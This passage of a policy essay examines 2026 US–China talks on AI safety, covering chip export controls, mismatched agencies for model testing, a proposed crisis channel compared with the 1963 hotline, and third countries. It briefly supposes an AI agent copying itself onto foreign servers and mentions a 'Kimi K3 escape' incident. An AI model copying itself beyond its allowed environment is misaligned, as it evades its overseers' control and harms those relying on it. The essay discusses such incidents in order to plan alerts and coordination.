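Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Its rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the presidents met. On 12 November, before the rule appeared, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China.

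Xi met Trump anyway, and Xinhua described the meeting as positive and constructive. This is some evidence that the two governments can keep safety talks separate from export controls, as MacCarthy and Schonander hoped. But the separation has so far favoured Washington. American officials kept the controls out of the talks and then tightened them, while Chinese officials won no concessions on the subject they care about most. Beijing may have accepted this for the sake of the tariff truce, or it may plan to raise the issue later. If each new round of talks comes with another restriction, Chinese officials will find the talks harder to defend at home.

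It isn't obvious what the United States could offer if it decided to bargain. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they built up their own supply. Offering more H200s would therefore earn little goodwill. Rented computing power abroad is worth much more to Chinese developers such as Moonshot, but if the American government restored access to it, it would also speed up the models it worries about. Washington would most regret granting the concession Beijing most wants, which is a good reason to leave chips out of the talks for as long as China will accept it.

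### Agencies without counterparts

The Asia Society accepts that distrust is fundamental, but thinks a more practical obstacle may stop the talks first. Neither country has a single institution that can test frontier models, judge threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, deal with foreign governments and get a decision from the president. Each country divides these jobs among different agencies, and one country's agencies don't correspond exactly to the other's.

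| Job | Closest American body | Closest Chinese body |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI | Some members of CnAISDA, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Clearing models for release | None; reviews are voluntary | Cyberspace Administration, which registers models |
| Judging cyber threats | National Security Agency and other security bodies | Ministries of public security and state security |
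| Trade controls and industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning commission and several ministries |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Leading the 2026 talks | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

The first row is the most important for shared testing, but its two bodies are among the worst matched. CAISI is a government agency with agreements to test models from five leading American developers. CnAISDA is a network that doesn't test models, though some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its presence at a joint test awkward.

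CAISI has its own political problems. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test results, although CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether an agreement with CAISI would bind anyone else in Washington.

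A third American body, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. China's technical institutes don't appear to have similar arrangements. The Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear misuse may be an easier first subject for talks than hacking, because the United States suspects China of attacking its infrastructure and copying its models. Tests in these fields are extremely sensitive, so the talks would work best if the two sides discussed which abilities count as dangerous without exchanging the tests.

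The missing counterparts would also slow down an alert. If engineers at a Chinese company discovered that one of their agents had copied itself onto American servers, they might tell the regulator, which would ask the state security ministry what it may disclose. The ministry would inform He Lifeng's office, which would call the Treasury. The Treasury has no model testers, so it would call CAISI. If each of these five handovers took two hours, the first American who understands the problem would hear about it ten hours after the Chinese engineers did. A direct line between technical teams, with senior officials informed at the same time, could cut this to an hour or two, but each government would first have to choose its team and allow it to speak.

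Different assumptions can derail even friendly technical talks. Chinese researchers argue that assessing a model's safety properly requires access to it, which officials in Washington can easily take as a request for American technology. To Beijing, American laboratories look like part of the state because they cooperate closely with security agencies.

The events of 2026 support the Asia Society's warning that approval from leaders, without agencies to carry it out, creates "a channel, not a process". The two governments went from proposal to agreement in less than a week, and little visible progress followed. But the lack of agencies is partly a political choice. Either president could quickly name a responsible body, so Trump's dislike of guardrails explains the delay about as well as bureaucracy does.

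### Progress so far

| Sign of progress | Geneva and Lima, 2024 | The 2026 talks, by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Named officials | Heads of delegation | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks; no names for the channel |
| Written procedure | None | None published |
| Test or drill | None | None announced |
| Survival of a dispute | Lapsed with the change of president | Presidents met despite new chip rules; November round unconfirmed |

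Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the equipment and the cable route. The first test message went through 71 days later, on 30 August, and operators then tested the line every hour. The AI channel has made less visible progress. By 5 December 2026, also 71 days after Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

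The 1963 link was simpler in one way, because it connected two leaders who could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency, while an AI channel has to include companies and technical staff. But the older example also suggests that the two governments could open a line and exchange routine test messages now, then negotiate thresholds later. Regular tests would at least show whether each side responds.

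### Countries outside the talks

Other governments have reason to worry about what the US and China might agree on without them. Their developers might have to meet a definition of "major risk" written without them, and a deal on chips would affect suppliers such as the Netherlands and South Korea. Countries affected by an incident might also hear about it late, since neither the US nor China has promised to pass on an alert.

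Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to be heard in the discussion. The demand is fair, but it also suits Beijing, which according to the Asia Society tries to steer AI governance towards the United Nations and organisations that China leads. A secret bargain is not a pressing concern for now, because the two governments have agreed on so little. Late warnings are a more immediate risk and easier to fix. Each side could promise to forward any alert to countries that the incident might affect. After the Kimi K3 escape, Britain would be an obvious country to include.

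### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up most of their time. They still have to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about the tariff truce, which they extended in September by only two months. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". On AI, a realistic result would be to name the people who will answer the line and set a date for its first test.
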